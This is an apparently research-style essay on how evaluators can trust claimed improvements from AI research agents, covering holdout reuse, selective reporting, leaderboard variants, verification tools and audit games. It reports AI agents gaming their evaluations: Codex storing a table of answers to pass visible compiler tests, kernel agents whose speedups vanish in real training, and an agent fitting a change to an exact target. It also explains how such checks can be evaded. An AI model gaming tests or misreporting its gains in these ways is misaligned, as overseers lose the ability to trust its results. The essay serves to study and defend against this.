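The evaluator can remove this bias by measuring the winner again on data not used to choose it, and counting only the second score. But that score stays unbiased only if the agent doesn't use it to decide what to try next.

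### Why a hidden test wears out

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, lets participants submit predictions repeatedly. After each submission, it shows them a score computed on part of the hidden answers. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how a participant could exploit those scores without knowing anything about the competition's subject.

Suppose the score depends on 4,000 hidden yes-or-no labels. The participant submits 500 lists of random guesses, discards every list that got fewer than half of the labels right, and takes a majority vote of the remaining lists for each label. The remaining lists are on average only about 0.6 percentage points more accurate than chance, but the vote adds these small advantages together. The combined list gets about 58% of the 4,000 labels right, compared with about 52% for the best single list, but it would do no better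 than chance on new labels.

The false gain from this attack grows in proportion to √(*k*/*n*), where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* is the number of hidden labels. If the number of submissions rose tenfold, the evaluator would need ten times as many labels to keep the false gain constant.

An agent can carry out much the same attack without planning it, by trying many small changes, keeping those that raise the score and combining them. *MAGNET* (2026) describes an automated research loop that uses a single evaluation set to find errors, choose between models and decide when to stop. It acknowledges the danger and recommends a separate test set for the final report.

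*Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) does separate the two. Its agents may use one evaluator freely during the search but may not use a second, held-out evaluator to guide their decisions. But the stated goal is to return the candidate with the highest held-out score. Anyone who picked that candidate by scoring every one on the held-out data would reintroduce the selection bias and need a third dataset to get an unbiased score.

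### Showing the agent less

Blum and Hardt's Ladder algorithm slows this wear by telling participants only about clear improvements. It works with the loss, for instance the share of labels that a submission gets wrong:

1. Choose a step size *η*, such as 0.01, and start with no recorded best.
2. Compute the new submission's loss on the hidden data without showing it.
3. If the loss is lower than the recorded best by more than *η*, round it to the nearest multiple of *η*, record it as the new best and show it.
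4. Otherwise, show the old best again.

A loss lies between 0 and 1, so with steps of 0.01 the participant can see only about 100 improvements, even after many thousands of submissions. In the random-guess attack, most lists would produce no new information. With a suitable step size, the gap between the recorded best and the lowest true loss so far is, with high probability, at most of the order of

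$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

The error bound now depends on the number of submissions only through a logarithm, but it shrinks slowly with extra data. Halving it takes roughly eight times as many labels. The guarantee also covers only the best result so far, so a participant learns nothing precise about a submission that failed to improve on it.

Honest participants seem to lose little under the Ladder. Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition through a version that sets its own step size, and only a few places in the top ten changed. The replay doesn't show that the Ladder was needed, because that competition had seen little overfitting (gains that hold only on the test data).

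A participant with several accounts can weaken the protection. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of hidden data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. An agent that can start copies of itself can in effect have any number of accounts, unless the evaluator keeps one shared record for all the copies.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, offer an alternative that answers every question with a number. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, compares a model's average score on the training data, which the agent already has, with its average on the hidden data:

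- If the two differ by less than a threshold of, say, 0.01 plus a little random noise, the agent gets the training average back. It learns only that the two roughly agree.
- If they differ by more, the agent gets the hidden average with random noise added, and the evaluator deducts one from a fixed budget.
- When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering.

A model that scores 92.0% on the training data and 91.6% on the hidden data would usually get the answer 92.0%. A model that memorised its training data and scored 99% on it but 90% on the hidden data would get an answer near 90% and use up one unit of the budget. The noise hides the influence of any single hidden example, so the agent can't adapt its next model to that example. The amount of hidden data needed for a given accuracy grows with the logarithm of the number of questions, and at most in proportion to the budget.

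Large neural networks often fit their training data almost perfectly, so they would exhaust the budget quickly. But Dwork and colleagues' guarantee still holds if the first estimate comes from another source, so an evaluator could use a public practice test instead of the training data.

### What research agents do with a score

The random-guess attack is a worst case, and ordinary agents may inflate their scores far less. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus develop models for eight machine-learning tasks, including image recognition and language modelling. The agents made up to several hundred attempts per task and received a score after each one. Their scores on the data they tuned against stayed close to their scores on data they never queried.

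Bertran and colleagues then replaced the score with a single bit showing whether the new model beat the agent's previous best. The agents did as well or slightly better on all eight tasks, so the exact score had helped them little.

One-bit answers also make the possible overfitting easy to bound. If an agent makes *T* attempts and *j* of them set a new best, the first attempt always counts as one, so the number of possible sequences of answers up to that point is

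$$N_j=\binom{T-1}{j-1}$$

For 50 attempts and seven improvements, that is about 14 million. The agent can therefore have arrived at no more than 14 million different models by way of the hidden data, and the margin of error depends only on the logarithm of that number:

$$\varepsilon_j=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N_j/\delta_j)}{2n}}$$

Here *δ_j* is the accepted risk of error for that improvement. With 5,000 hidden examples and a total risk of 5%, the margin is 2.4 percentage points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh. A sharper formula gave margins between 0.6 and 2.5 points on the five classification tasks, and the actual gaps were at most 1.9. An evaluator can certify an improvement when the margins around the old and new scores don't overlap, so many small gains would not be certified.

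Agents do overfit when pushed to. Bertran and colleagues told agents to maximise the score "at all costs" and gave them the validation examples. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on untouched data. The team then gave a fresh agent the training data and a description of the method, at most 128 tokens long. It failed to reproduce the result at each of those 38 checkpoints, but at only 6 of the other 64.

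Evaluators can use this as a check. If a new method really is better, a second agent should be able to obtain most of the gain from a short description of it. The check requires another training run, and it can reject a real gain that depends on details too long to fit in the description. Subtler overfitting may also be harder to catch than in this experiment, where some agents trained directly on the validation examples.

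Telling agents that a hidden test exists may also help. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), coding agents wrote software that detects and divides up passages in recordings of Quran recitation. One paragraph telling them that held-out data existed was enough to end literal memorisation of the visible examples. A large difference in raw scores between agents also disappeared, leaving a narrower difference in how well their programs handled rare events.

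### When silence is bad news

In the cases so far, the evaluator knew about every attempt. Often, though, the agent or its developer makes attempts in private and chooses which to report. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) shows that this choice is harmless under one condition. His example is a salesman who can hide facts about a product but can't falsify them. Sanford Grossman made essentially the same argument in a 1980 paper on warranties and the disclosure of product quality.

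Suppose an agent's score is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, and the evaluator gives an agent that reports nothing the average score of 50. Every agent with a score above 50 then reports it. The agents that are still silent now average 25, so those above 25 report as well, and so on until only an agent with a score of 0 has no reason to report. The evaluator learns every score by assuming the worst about anything an agent leaves out.

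An evaluator can draw conclusions from unreported results only if it can tell that something is missing. If the agent must take ten named tests and reports nine, the evaluator can assume that the tenth went badly. But when the agent reports one excellent run, the evaluator can't tell whether there was one run or a hundred. Milgrom noted that his model assumes the buyer can detect when the seller conceals information, and he didn't explore the case where the buyer can't verify the number of observations.

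A high score is weaker evidence of improvement when it is the best of many runs. An agent that hasn't improved will score at least 1.9*s* above its true level in about 3% of single runs, so a score that high from a single run is fairly strong evidence of improvement. The best of 20 runs will be that high 44% of the time. The best of 100 will be that high 95% of the time, so it provides almost no evidence of improvement.

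Sometimes a receiver can work out how many tests a sender must have run. In Henry's *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results* (2009), the sender discloses everything in equilibrium even though the receiver can't observe the research. But the sender has to do more research than it would if the receiver could observe it, and ends up worse off. This extra research resembles the wasteful tests that leave an honest agent with little profit.

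Agents seldom fix the number of runs beforehand, though. They stop when they get a good result, and *Experimentation and Manipulation with Preregistration* (Felgenhauer, 2021) points out that a receiver generally can't deduce how many experiments were run when each decision to continue depends on earlier results. People also fail to correct fully for selection. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2024) found in a laboratory experiment that some receivers partly neglected that senders had chosen which evidence to show.

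Making every test visible isn't always best for the receiver. Henry notes that the extra research can benefit society, and Herresthal (2022), in *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, finds cases in which hidden testing leaves both sides better off. However, to judge how much of a claimed improvement could be luck, the evaluator needs to know at least the number of runs.

An evaluator who can't observe the runs can still decide when to request more evidence. Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez (2026), in *When to Request Evidence?*, take their example from liver transplants. Hospitals promptly report test results that raise a patient's priority but wait until the deadline to report those that lower it. In the model, when the sender would benefit from such manipulation, the receiver should be more likely to request a further test after a report that favours the sender. An evaluator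 with a limited budget should likewise start by rerunning the tests that gave impressive results.

### Twenty-seven private models

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that some companies tested many private models there and published only the score of the one they chose. The paper counted 27 private variants from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

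Researchers entered the same model twice under different names to measure the role of luck. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points, so the scores were statistically compatible, but a company that published only the higher one would have gained a few places by chance.

Singh and colleagues and LMArena, which ran the leaderboard, disagree about how much 27 attempts can raise a score. Singh and colleagues' simulation put the gain at about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another, which is inconsistent. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected that the simulation used an arbitrary spread between models. LMArena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said that it fades as new votes arrive.

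The selection formula gives a rough check. For a model that wins half of its comparisons, the score has a standard deviation of about 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 after 3,000. The best of 27 identical models would therefore look about 22 points better than it is after 1,000 votes, and the best of 50 about 14 points better after 3,000. This is close to LMArena's estimate and far below 100. Variants that really differ can produce a larger lead, but part of that lead is then real, at least as judged by voters.

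Singh and colleagues wanted the leaderboard to publish every score permanently and to limit private variants, for example to three at a time. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), still allows developers to test several variants privately and withdraw them. Arena marks the released model's score as preliminary until it has collected enough fresh votes.

Fresh votes are a good way to correct for luck, provided that they outweigh the old ones. If the old votes stay in the average, a false lead of 22 points from the first 1,000 votes shrinks to between 5 and 6 points after 3,000 more. But the public still can't tell from fresh votes how many variants a company tried, and the company keeps any advantage it gained by learning what Arena's voters like.

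### Tying a result to a run

A developer can make private selection harder by publishing the planned number of runs, the scoring rule and a hash of the agent's code before the test begins. This registration takes little effort and shows that the plan came before the reported result, but it doesn't rule out earlier unreported runs. If the registered run uses fresh data, lucky scores from earlier runs won't carry over. But if the same test gives the same score each time, the developer can find a high-scoring agent first and register it afterwards.

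Registration can also encourage researchers to fake results outright. In Felgenhauer's example, a researcher thinks a claim has an even chance of being true. An experiment costs 0.15 and gives the right answer 80% of the time, while a faked positive result costs 0.75. Publishing the claim is worth 1 to the researcher if it is true and 0.7 if it is false.

After one negative result, the claim has only a 20% chance of being true. Faking a result would then bring the researcher an average net gain of 0.01, while another honest experiment would bring 0.12, so without registration the researcher runs up to four experiments and then gives up. Registration allows only one experiment, so the researcher fakes the result instead. If the journal gains 1 from a true publication and loses 1 from a false one, registration lowers its average gain from 0.204 to 0.

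The outcome depends on the cost of faking. If faking cost 0.77 instead of 0.75, the researcher would accept the negative result and the journal's payoff would rise to 0.30. Registration is therefore most useful when the grader is already hard to tamper with.

An evaluator can also keep a log that the agent has no permission to edit. If each entry includes a hash of the one before it, anyone who holds the latest hash can detect a later change or deletion. The log takes little storage and shows the order of the recorded runs. It doesn't prove that an entry was accurate when the software wrote it, and it omits runs that took place elsewhere. To count every run, the evaluator has to keep the only copy of the hidden test behind the service that writes the log.

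When the developer runs the test on its own machines, a secure hardware feature called attestation can provide evidence that a particular program produced a particular result on a genuine chip. The processor computes a hash of the program it is running and signs the hash and the output with a key that the manufacturer built in. The evaluator then checks the signature. The slowdown is often modest, but the evaluator needs suitable hardware, has to review the program and must trust the manufacturer. Attestation can't correct a flawed grader or reveal runs that the developer chose not to submit. Researchers have also extracted secret keys from several such chips, sometimes through physical access, which a developer has to its own machines.

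A zero-knowledge proof lets the evaluator verify a model's score without trusting the chip. The developer publishes a hash of its model's weights, the evaluator chooses a test, and the developer produces a proof that the model with that hash scores, say, 83%. The evaluator can check the proof without seeing the weights. If the evaluator writes the test after the developer publishes the hash, the developer can't have trained that model on the answers.

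Producing such a proof has often taken thousands of times more computation than running the model, which is impractical for long agent runs. The developer could still test 100 models privately and prove only the best one's score. The proof also can't establish a speedup, because it covers the calculation and not how long a machine took to perform it.

Claims about how a model was trained are harder to verify than its scores. In 2021 Hengrui Jia, Nicolas Papernot and colleagues proposed a method called proof-of-learning. The developer saves copies of the model during training and records which data it used between them. A verifier repeats only some of the steps and checks that each one leads roughly to the next saved copy. The match can only be approximate because the same training step can give slightly different results on different hardware. The method was supposed to make faking a training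 history take at least as much work as real training.

In 2022, Rui Zhang and colleagues showed that someone who has only the finished model can fake a training history with less computation than real training takes. They chose the intermediate copies, then altered the training data slightly until training appeared to lead from each copy to the next. In 2023, Congyu Fang, Jia, Papernot and others found that the verifier could defeat earlier attacks by changing its settings, but they built attacks that needed less computation and worked under many different settings. They concluded that nobody can make proof-of-learning provably secure without a better understanding of how neural networks learn.

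## Whether a gain carries over to new tasks and real use

Even proof that a model scored 83% on one test doesn't show how well it would do on another test or in real use. An evaluator can learn a lot by checking, because a trick that raises the score on one test usually fails on the next.

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build large programs, including a C compiler, from a written specification. The agents could run a visible set of tests as often as they liked. On the compiler task, OpenAI's Codex used the machine's existing compiler to work out what each visible test program should print, and stored the answers in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" just looked up each input in this table. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

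Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search software around Codex kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

Like the hidden inputs in Accelerate Bench, the hidden tests exposed the table without creating extra work for an honest agent. When an agent claims to have improved itself, new tasks should also expose tricks, provided those tasks played no part in the improvement.

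### An agent that rewrites its own code

Srikanth and colleagues at the company Weco AI tested their self-improving agent AIDE² this way. It runs one loop inside another.

In the inner loop, a research agent receives working code and a metric to improve, such as a model's accuracy. It edits the code and sees a public score after each attempt. Once it has spent a fixed dollar budget on model calls and running its code, it submits one solution of its choice. A grader scores that solution on private data. The agent's grade is its average private score over all the tasks.

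In the outer loop, a second agent reads earlier versions of the research agent along with their grades, and rewrites the best version so far. The rewrite replaces that version only if it gets a higher grade. The research agent never sees the grade, and the fixed budget prevents a rewrite from scoring higher just by using more resources. Only the scaffold changes, since the research agent always ran on Gemini 3 Flash and the second agent on Claude Opus 4.7.

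In eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and seven met the rule for acceptance. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The production agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years scored 0.749 on the same tasks. In two further runs, two and four rewrites met the rule.

The private grade changed some decisions. Across the three runs, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current best version on the public score, so a rule that used the public score would have accepted them. Some may have been rejected by chance, since grades vary from run to run.

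The final grade is still the best of about a hundred, so part of it is probably luck. The outer agent also saw every grade, so the private data was hidden from only one of the two agents. Instead of relying on the grade, Srikanth and colleagues used four benchmarks that had no influence on the run to test whether the gains carry over to other tasks.

### Results on four outside benchmarks

The table shows the run's starting agent, the versions accepted at steps 47 and 85, and Weco's production agent. The ± values are standard errors. Each row has its own scale, and higher is better.

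| Benchmark | Starting agent | Step 47 | Step 85 | Production agent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ALE-Bench (optimisation contests) | 1536 ± 33 | 1713 ± 26 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning contests) | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench (machine-learning research), % | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

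The final version beat the starting agent on all four, each time by more than two and a half standard errors of the difference. That is good evidence that the agent really improved.

The evidence that the new agent overtook the production agent is weaker. Its lead is negligible on FML-Bench and about one standard error on MLE-Bench. It won clearly on ALE-Bench, but the production agent was a weak baseline there because it did no better than the stripped-down agent that the run began with. Srikanth and colleagues show that the production agent is strong by comparing it with six others on FML-Bench, where the new agent's lead over it is smallest.

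The weather result comes from one task with three runs per agent, but it is hard to explain as a trick. The agents had to improve the core of a physics-based forecasting model, and none of the tasks used for selection were similar. Both improved versions found the same kind of change in every run, while the starting agent and the production agent each found something comparable in at most one of three runs.

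The final agent's shorter prompts are also a plausible reason for the gains to carry over. The starting agent put the whole history of its attempts into most of its prompts, so the prompts kept growing. The final version replaces that history with a short summary, and by the end of a run its prompts were about 50 times smaller on two of the benchmarks. Shorter prompts allow more attempts on a fixed budget, which should help with almost any long task.

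The final scaffold helped other models too, though less evenly. On ALE-Bench, with $20 per run, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 in the final scaffold, while the much more expensive Claude Fable 5 scored 1796 in the starting scaffold. On MLE-Bench, Fable 5 did about equally well in both scaffolds.

### A rewrite that repaired the grader

The final version of the new agent's code included a patch that affected the evaluation itself. The private scoring script for one task failed on every test case if a single case failed, and the patch prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the flaw when it could have exploited it.

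The repair still makes the grade harder to interpret, because fixing a broken grader can raise an agent's grade even if its research is no better. And if an agent's code can change how a private scoring script runs, a later rewrite of that code might make the script run in the agent's favour. The outside benchmarks have their own scoring, so the repair can't account for the gains there.

Reading the new agent's code would have been a poor substitute for these tests. The code contains a rule meant to guard against lucky scores by penalising solutions that stand out from the other top candidates. But when Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule on the outside benchmarks, they found that it had never changed which solution the agent chose.

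### Kernels inside real training runs

Weco's researchers also checked whether the new agent's results were more trustworthy. They took the method from a GPU kernel study that Zhao and colleagues include in *SpecBench* as an earlier version of their work.

Zhao and colleagues had agents speed up 43 kernels from KernelBench. The public score was each kernel's speed when run by itself. For the private score, they put the kernel into a complete training run and measured how fast the model trained. They counted a case as reward hacking if the kernel got faster by itself but the training run got no faster or crashed.

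By that definition, 73.8% of the results were reward hacking. The share of tasks with a public gain exceeded the share with a real gain by 26.4 percentage points after 10 search steps, and the gap widened to 57.8 points after 100 steps.

Asking the agents to review their own work for signs of cheating gave mixed results. When they did so after every new best score, the rate on the kernel tasks was 59.1%, compared with 78.5% without reviews. On ten programming-contest tasks, the rate was higher with the same reviews, at 64.8% compared with 44.1%.

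"Reward hacking" is a broad label here, because it can include honest work. If a kernel takes up a fraction *f* of the training time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole training run becomes faster by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

Doubling the speed of a kernel that takes up 2% of training time speeds up training by only 1%, which timing noise could hide. The rate therefore mixes fake speedups with real ones that hardly affect training time, and neither helps someone who wants faster training.

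Srikanth and colleagues tested 38 pairings of a kernel with a training run, using a text model and two kinds of image model. They used a different threshold, counting a kernel as reward hacking if it was more than 2% faster by itself and either crashed in training or kept less than half of its speedup there. The reward hacking rate was 55% for the starting agent, 39% for the version from step 47, 32% for the final version and 39% for the production agent.

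These percentages correspond to 21, 15, 12 and 15 pairings. A fall from 21 to 12 is fairly unlikely to be chance, although the pairings aren't fully independent if the same kernel appears in several of them. The three-pairing difference between the final version and the production agent could easily be chance. The rate also has to be considered alongside the number of kernels that got faster, because an agent that never sped up a kernel would score 0%, the best possible rate.

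Kernels were not among the selection tasks, so nothing in the run rewarded this change directly. Srikanth and colleagues can't tell which rewrites caused it. One candidate is a sentence, added to every coding prompt in the final version, that reminds the model a private test will follow. In the experiments with Quran recordings, a similar reminder stopped agents from memorising examples. If the sentence is the cause, editing the prompt could remove the improvement.

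### Whether the improved agent is a better improver

If each improved agent were also better at finding the next improvement, progress could speed up. Srikanth and colleagues tested this in six runs that all started from the same inner agent. The version from step 47 controlled the outer loop for three runs of 50 steps, and the production agent controlled it for another three.

The average final grades were 0.780 with the improved agent in charge and 0.782 with the production agent. The improved agent got close to its final level after about 20 steps and the production agent after about 40, but the runs varied so much that Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive.

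A standard rule of thumb shows how many runs a firm answer would take. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference *d* between two agents, at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs about

$$n \approx 16\left(\frac{s}{d}\right)^2$$

runs of each agent, where *s* is the standard deviation from run to run. Suppose that *s* is 0.01. Detecting a difference of 0.01 then takes 16 runs of each agent, and detecting a difference of 0.002 takes 400. The original 100-step run took eight days, so a 50-step run would take about four. Weco calls the cost of settling the question prohibitive.

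### Forty reruns of a ninety-second program

Repeating a run takes much less compute in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy on eight GPUs as fast as possible. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two.

Contributors have to time the old and new code on the same hardware. In one case the official record was 86.10 seconds, but the record code took 86.74 seconds on the next contributor's machine. The new code took 86.22 seconds on that machine, which was 0.52 seconds faster than the old code but would have looked like a slowdown against the official record. The maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, verified the 0.52-second difference and subtracted it from the old record to get a new one of 85.58 seconds.

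METR (2026) gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record of 85.56 seconds from March 2026. METR instructed the agents to confirm promising changes with eight runs, then reran every claimed gain more than 40 times, which takes about an hour of training time per claim. The gains claimed by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared in the reruns. Claude Opus 4.8 kept an improvement of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 kept about 1%.

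Reruns remove luck, but a trick that works every time will still pass them. GPT-5.5 had switched off part of the training once the model being trained came within about 0.001 of the target, a change fitted to that exact target. The maintainer reviewed the changes that survived the reruns and rejected this one as brittle. The maintainer estimated that about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's came from changes worth accepting, including GPT-5.5's faster way of loading the training data.

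Reruns also can't show where an idea came from. When METR started agents from a record set in 2024, Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements", and it used ideas from later records. METR discarded those runs as evidence. It chose the 2026 starting point because none of the models showed any knowledge of the records that followed.

More recent models do better. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 runs with 18 models on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of seconds. The best validated results were 3,018 steps for Opus 4.8 and 2,726 for Fable 5. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents made about 10,000 runs using about 14,000 GPU-hours. Their best result lowered the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930. After that many attempts, a 2% gain is weak evidence of improvement until somebody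 repeats the winning run.

Some speedrun gains have helped developers train large models, but others may not. In a study of the contest's first 77 records, METR (2026) notes that the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 adopted Muon, a training method from the third record. METR also found that the four records credited partly to AI agents were real but relatively shallow improvements. Prime Intellect is not strongly convinced that methods from this kind of contest scale up. Testing one on a frontier model can cost millions of dollars, so the reruns are affordable only because the contest is so small.

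### Would a maintainer accept the change?

Ordinary software changes enter real use when a project's maintainers merge them, or accept them into the code. METR (2026) found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, even after allowing for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. Test results can therefore substantially overstate how many changes would be accepted. However, the agents, which dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, could not revise their work after feedback as a human programmer would, so the result does not set a limit on what they could have done.

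Cognition's benchmark FrontierCode tries to measure this directly. According to *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks and marking criteria for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. The criteria cover whether a change works and stays within its scope, as well as test quality and code style. In *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a solution that fails any criterion marked as blocking scores zero.

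An agent can't satisfy criteria like these with a table of answers. Most ways to look like a careful programmer here involve writing careful code, so faking an improvement takes nearly as much work as achieving it.

The new version also tested whether scores on the old one carry over. Six models that had scored between 47.0% and 54.6% on version 1.1 ranged from 23.9% to 45.5% on version 2.0. Claude Opus 5.5 lost 9 points, while SWE-2 lost 26 and fell from third place to last. Every model should score lower, because the new tasks are harder and the reference solutions change 67% more files. The larger losses could mean that some developers had tuned their models to the older tasks, or that those models handle large changes badly. Either way, the old scores were poor predictors of performance on larger tasks.

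The criteria are still fixed in advance, so they may miss a problem that a maintainer would notice when reading the code. Training a model against the criteria would also weaken them as evidence.

### When two tests share a flaw

Success on several tests is convincing only if the tests would fail in different ways. Suppose a trick that works on one test has a 10% chance of working on each of four others. If those chances are independent, it works on all four once in 10,000 cases. But suppose there is also a 5% chance that all the tests share a flaw that the trick exploits. The chance that it works on all of *n* further tests is then

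$$P = c + (1-c)\,q^n$$

where *c* is the chance of a shared flaw and *q* is the chance of passing each test without one. With these numbers *P* is just over 5%, and adding more tests of the same kind will never bring it below 5%.

A compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision shows how this can happen without cheating. It passes every program in a respected collection of more than 900 tests. Zhao and colleagues ran it on their own compiler task, where it passed 97.8% of the visible tests but only 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all the extra failures came from 61 tests that check whether a compiler rejects invalid programs. For instance, it accepted a program that passes three values to a function that takes two. The collection used during development contains only valid programs, so nobody had noticed the problem. If Zhao and colleagues' hidden tests had also contained only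 valid programs, the compiler would have passed nearly all the visible and hidden tests.

The four outside benchmarks for AIDE² each give the agent some code and a number to raise, as the selection tasks did. They are good evidence that the new agent is better at raising a number it has been given. But much of research consists of deciding which number is worth raising, and testing whether the agent has improved at that requires leaving the choice to the agent.

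## What checking costs, and how that changes the incentive to cheat

Rerunning a training program forty times, reading a trajectory and testing an agent on new tasks all take the evaluator's time or money. An evaluator who receives hundreds of reports a week will accept many unchecked, and an agent can fake those at no risk.

Biologists gave little attention to the receiver's side of signalling until 1991. In *The corruption of honest signalling*, Dawkins and Guilford (1991) pointed out that animals spend time and energy assessing signals as well as sending them. A stag that wants to hear how fast a rival can roar has to roar fast himself, because the rival starts slowly and speeds up only when challenged. Both may end up exhausted. Female sage grouse prefer males that turn up regularly at the display ground, so a female has to keep going there to see which males do.

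If a full assessment takes more effort than the extra information is worth, the receiver does better to rely on a signal that is easier to check but less reliable, such as a bird's plumage badge. Some signallers can then bluff. Occasional challenges, which Dawkins and Guilford call probing, keep bluffers rare but don't eliminate them, because probing is worthwhile only while there are enough bluffers to find. For an evaluator, the public score is the easily checked signal, and examining the trajectory is the full assessment.

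Animals can also assess rivals less often by remembering past contests. Hens fight when they first meet and afterwards mostly defer to the birds that beat them, which works because a hen's strength changes slowly. Stags can't do this, because they lose condition so fast during the mating season that last week's contest is a poor guide. An evaluator who trusts an agent because its previous version was honest is also relying on memory, but developers replace models so often that the evaluator's situation is closer to the stags' than to the hens'.

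Dawkins and Guilford made their case in words and examples, so we can't tell from it how many cheats to expect. Economists and game theorists have worked that out for similar problems.

### Which reports to check

In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, Townsend (1979) considers a firm that raises money for a project. Only the firm knows how the project turned out, unless somebody pays for an audit. Without an audit, the payment to the investor can't depend on the result, because the firm would always report whichever result meant paying least. The firm therefore pays a fixed sum, without an audit, when the project does well. When it reports that it can't pay that sum, an audit follows and the investor gets less. Townsend proved that, under certain assumptions, the best contract with fixed audit rules has this form, which resembles an ordinary bond with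 a bankruptcy clause.

The firm gains by reporting a bad result, so the audits cover bad results. AI agents gain by claiming large improvements, so the evaluator should audit large claims instead. It can skip auditing small claims if it rewards them all equally, for instance by giving no reward for any speedup below 2%.

The American rules for liver transplants follow a similar pattern. Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez report that hospitals must renew test results every seven days for the sickest group of patients, and every month, three months or year for less severe groups. A high severity score moves a patient up the queue, so hospitals must most often recheck the claims that help patients most. There may also be a medical reason, if the sickest patients' condition changes fastest.

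Townsend assumed that an audit always reveals the truth. He also showed that random audits can do better than fixed rules, because the chance of an audit may be enough to keep the firm honest, and fewer audits cost less. He considered this a major criticism of his own scheme, which used fixed rules.

### The inspection game

Game theorists model random checks as inspection games. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) lists applications including arms control, tax auditing and fare evasion. In a simple version for AI evaluation, the agent either fakes a report or reports honestly, and the evaluator either audits the report or accepts it.

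- An audit costs the evaluator *c* and exposes a fake with probability *d*.
- A fake that the evaluator accepts costs the evaluator *D*.
- The agent gains *g* from an accepted fake, loses *L* from an exposed one and gets 0 for an honest report.

Let *x* be the share of reports that are fakes. An audit saves the evaluator *D* if the report is a fake and the audit exposes it, so the average saving is *xdD*. The evaluator is indifferent between auditing and accepting when this equals the cost:

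$$x = \frac{c}{dD}$$

Let *a* be the share of reports that the evaluator audits. A fake then has a chance *ad* of exposure, and the agent is indifferent between faking and honesty when

$$(1-ad)\,g - ad\,L = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad a = \frac{g}{d(g+L)}$$

Suppose an audit costs 50 and exposes a fake 60% of the time, an accepted fake costs the evaluator 1,000, and the agent gains 10 from a successful fake and loses 40 from an exposed one. In equilibrium, 8.3% of reports are fakes (50/600), and the evaluator audits 33% of reports (10/30). Neither side can then gain by changing its behaviour, as in the hybrid equilibria of animal signalling.

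The table shows the effect of changing one number. The last column is the evaluator's average loss per report, counting both audits and accepted fakes.

| Change | Reports that are fakes | Reports audited | Evaluator's loss per report |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 8.3% | 33% | 83 |
| Penalty *L* doubles to 80 | 8.3% | 18.5% | 83 |
| Audit cost *c* halves to 25 | 4.2% | 33% | 42 |
| Detection rate *d* rises to 0.9 | 5.6% | 22% | 56 |

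Doubling the penalty leaves the number of fakes unchanged. A harsher penalty discourages faking at first, but the evaluator responds by auditing less, until faking is as attractive as before. Halving the cost of an audit halves the number of fakes, because cheaper audits are still worth running when fakes are half as common.

The evaluator's loss is *c*/*d*, whatever the values of *D*, *g* and *L*. If an accepted fake caused a loss of 10,000 instead of 1,000, there would be a tenth as many fakes, so the total loss would be the same. As long as the evaluator audits only when the expected savings cover the cost of the audit, it can reduce its loss only by making audits cheaper or more accurate.

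The audit rate rises with what the agent stands to gain. Dawkins and Guilford mention an observation that birds are more likely to respect a rival's plumage badge when food is scattered than when it lies in one place. A bird gains more by bluffing for a whole pile of food than for a single seed, so challenges should be more frequent when food is concentrated. In the example, doubling the agent's gain to 20 raises the audit rate from 33% to 56%.

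### A binding promise to audit

The evaluator can do much better by committing to an audit rate in advance. Suppose it binds itself to audit slightly more than a third of all reports, however rare fakes become. A fake then loses the agent a little on average, so fakes stop. The evaluator pays for the audits and loses nothing else:

$$ac = \frac{50}{3} \approx 17 \text{ per report}$$

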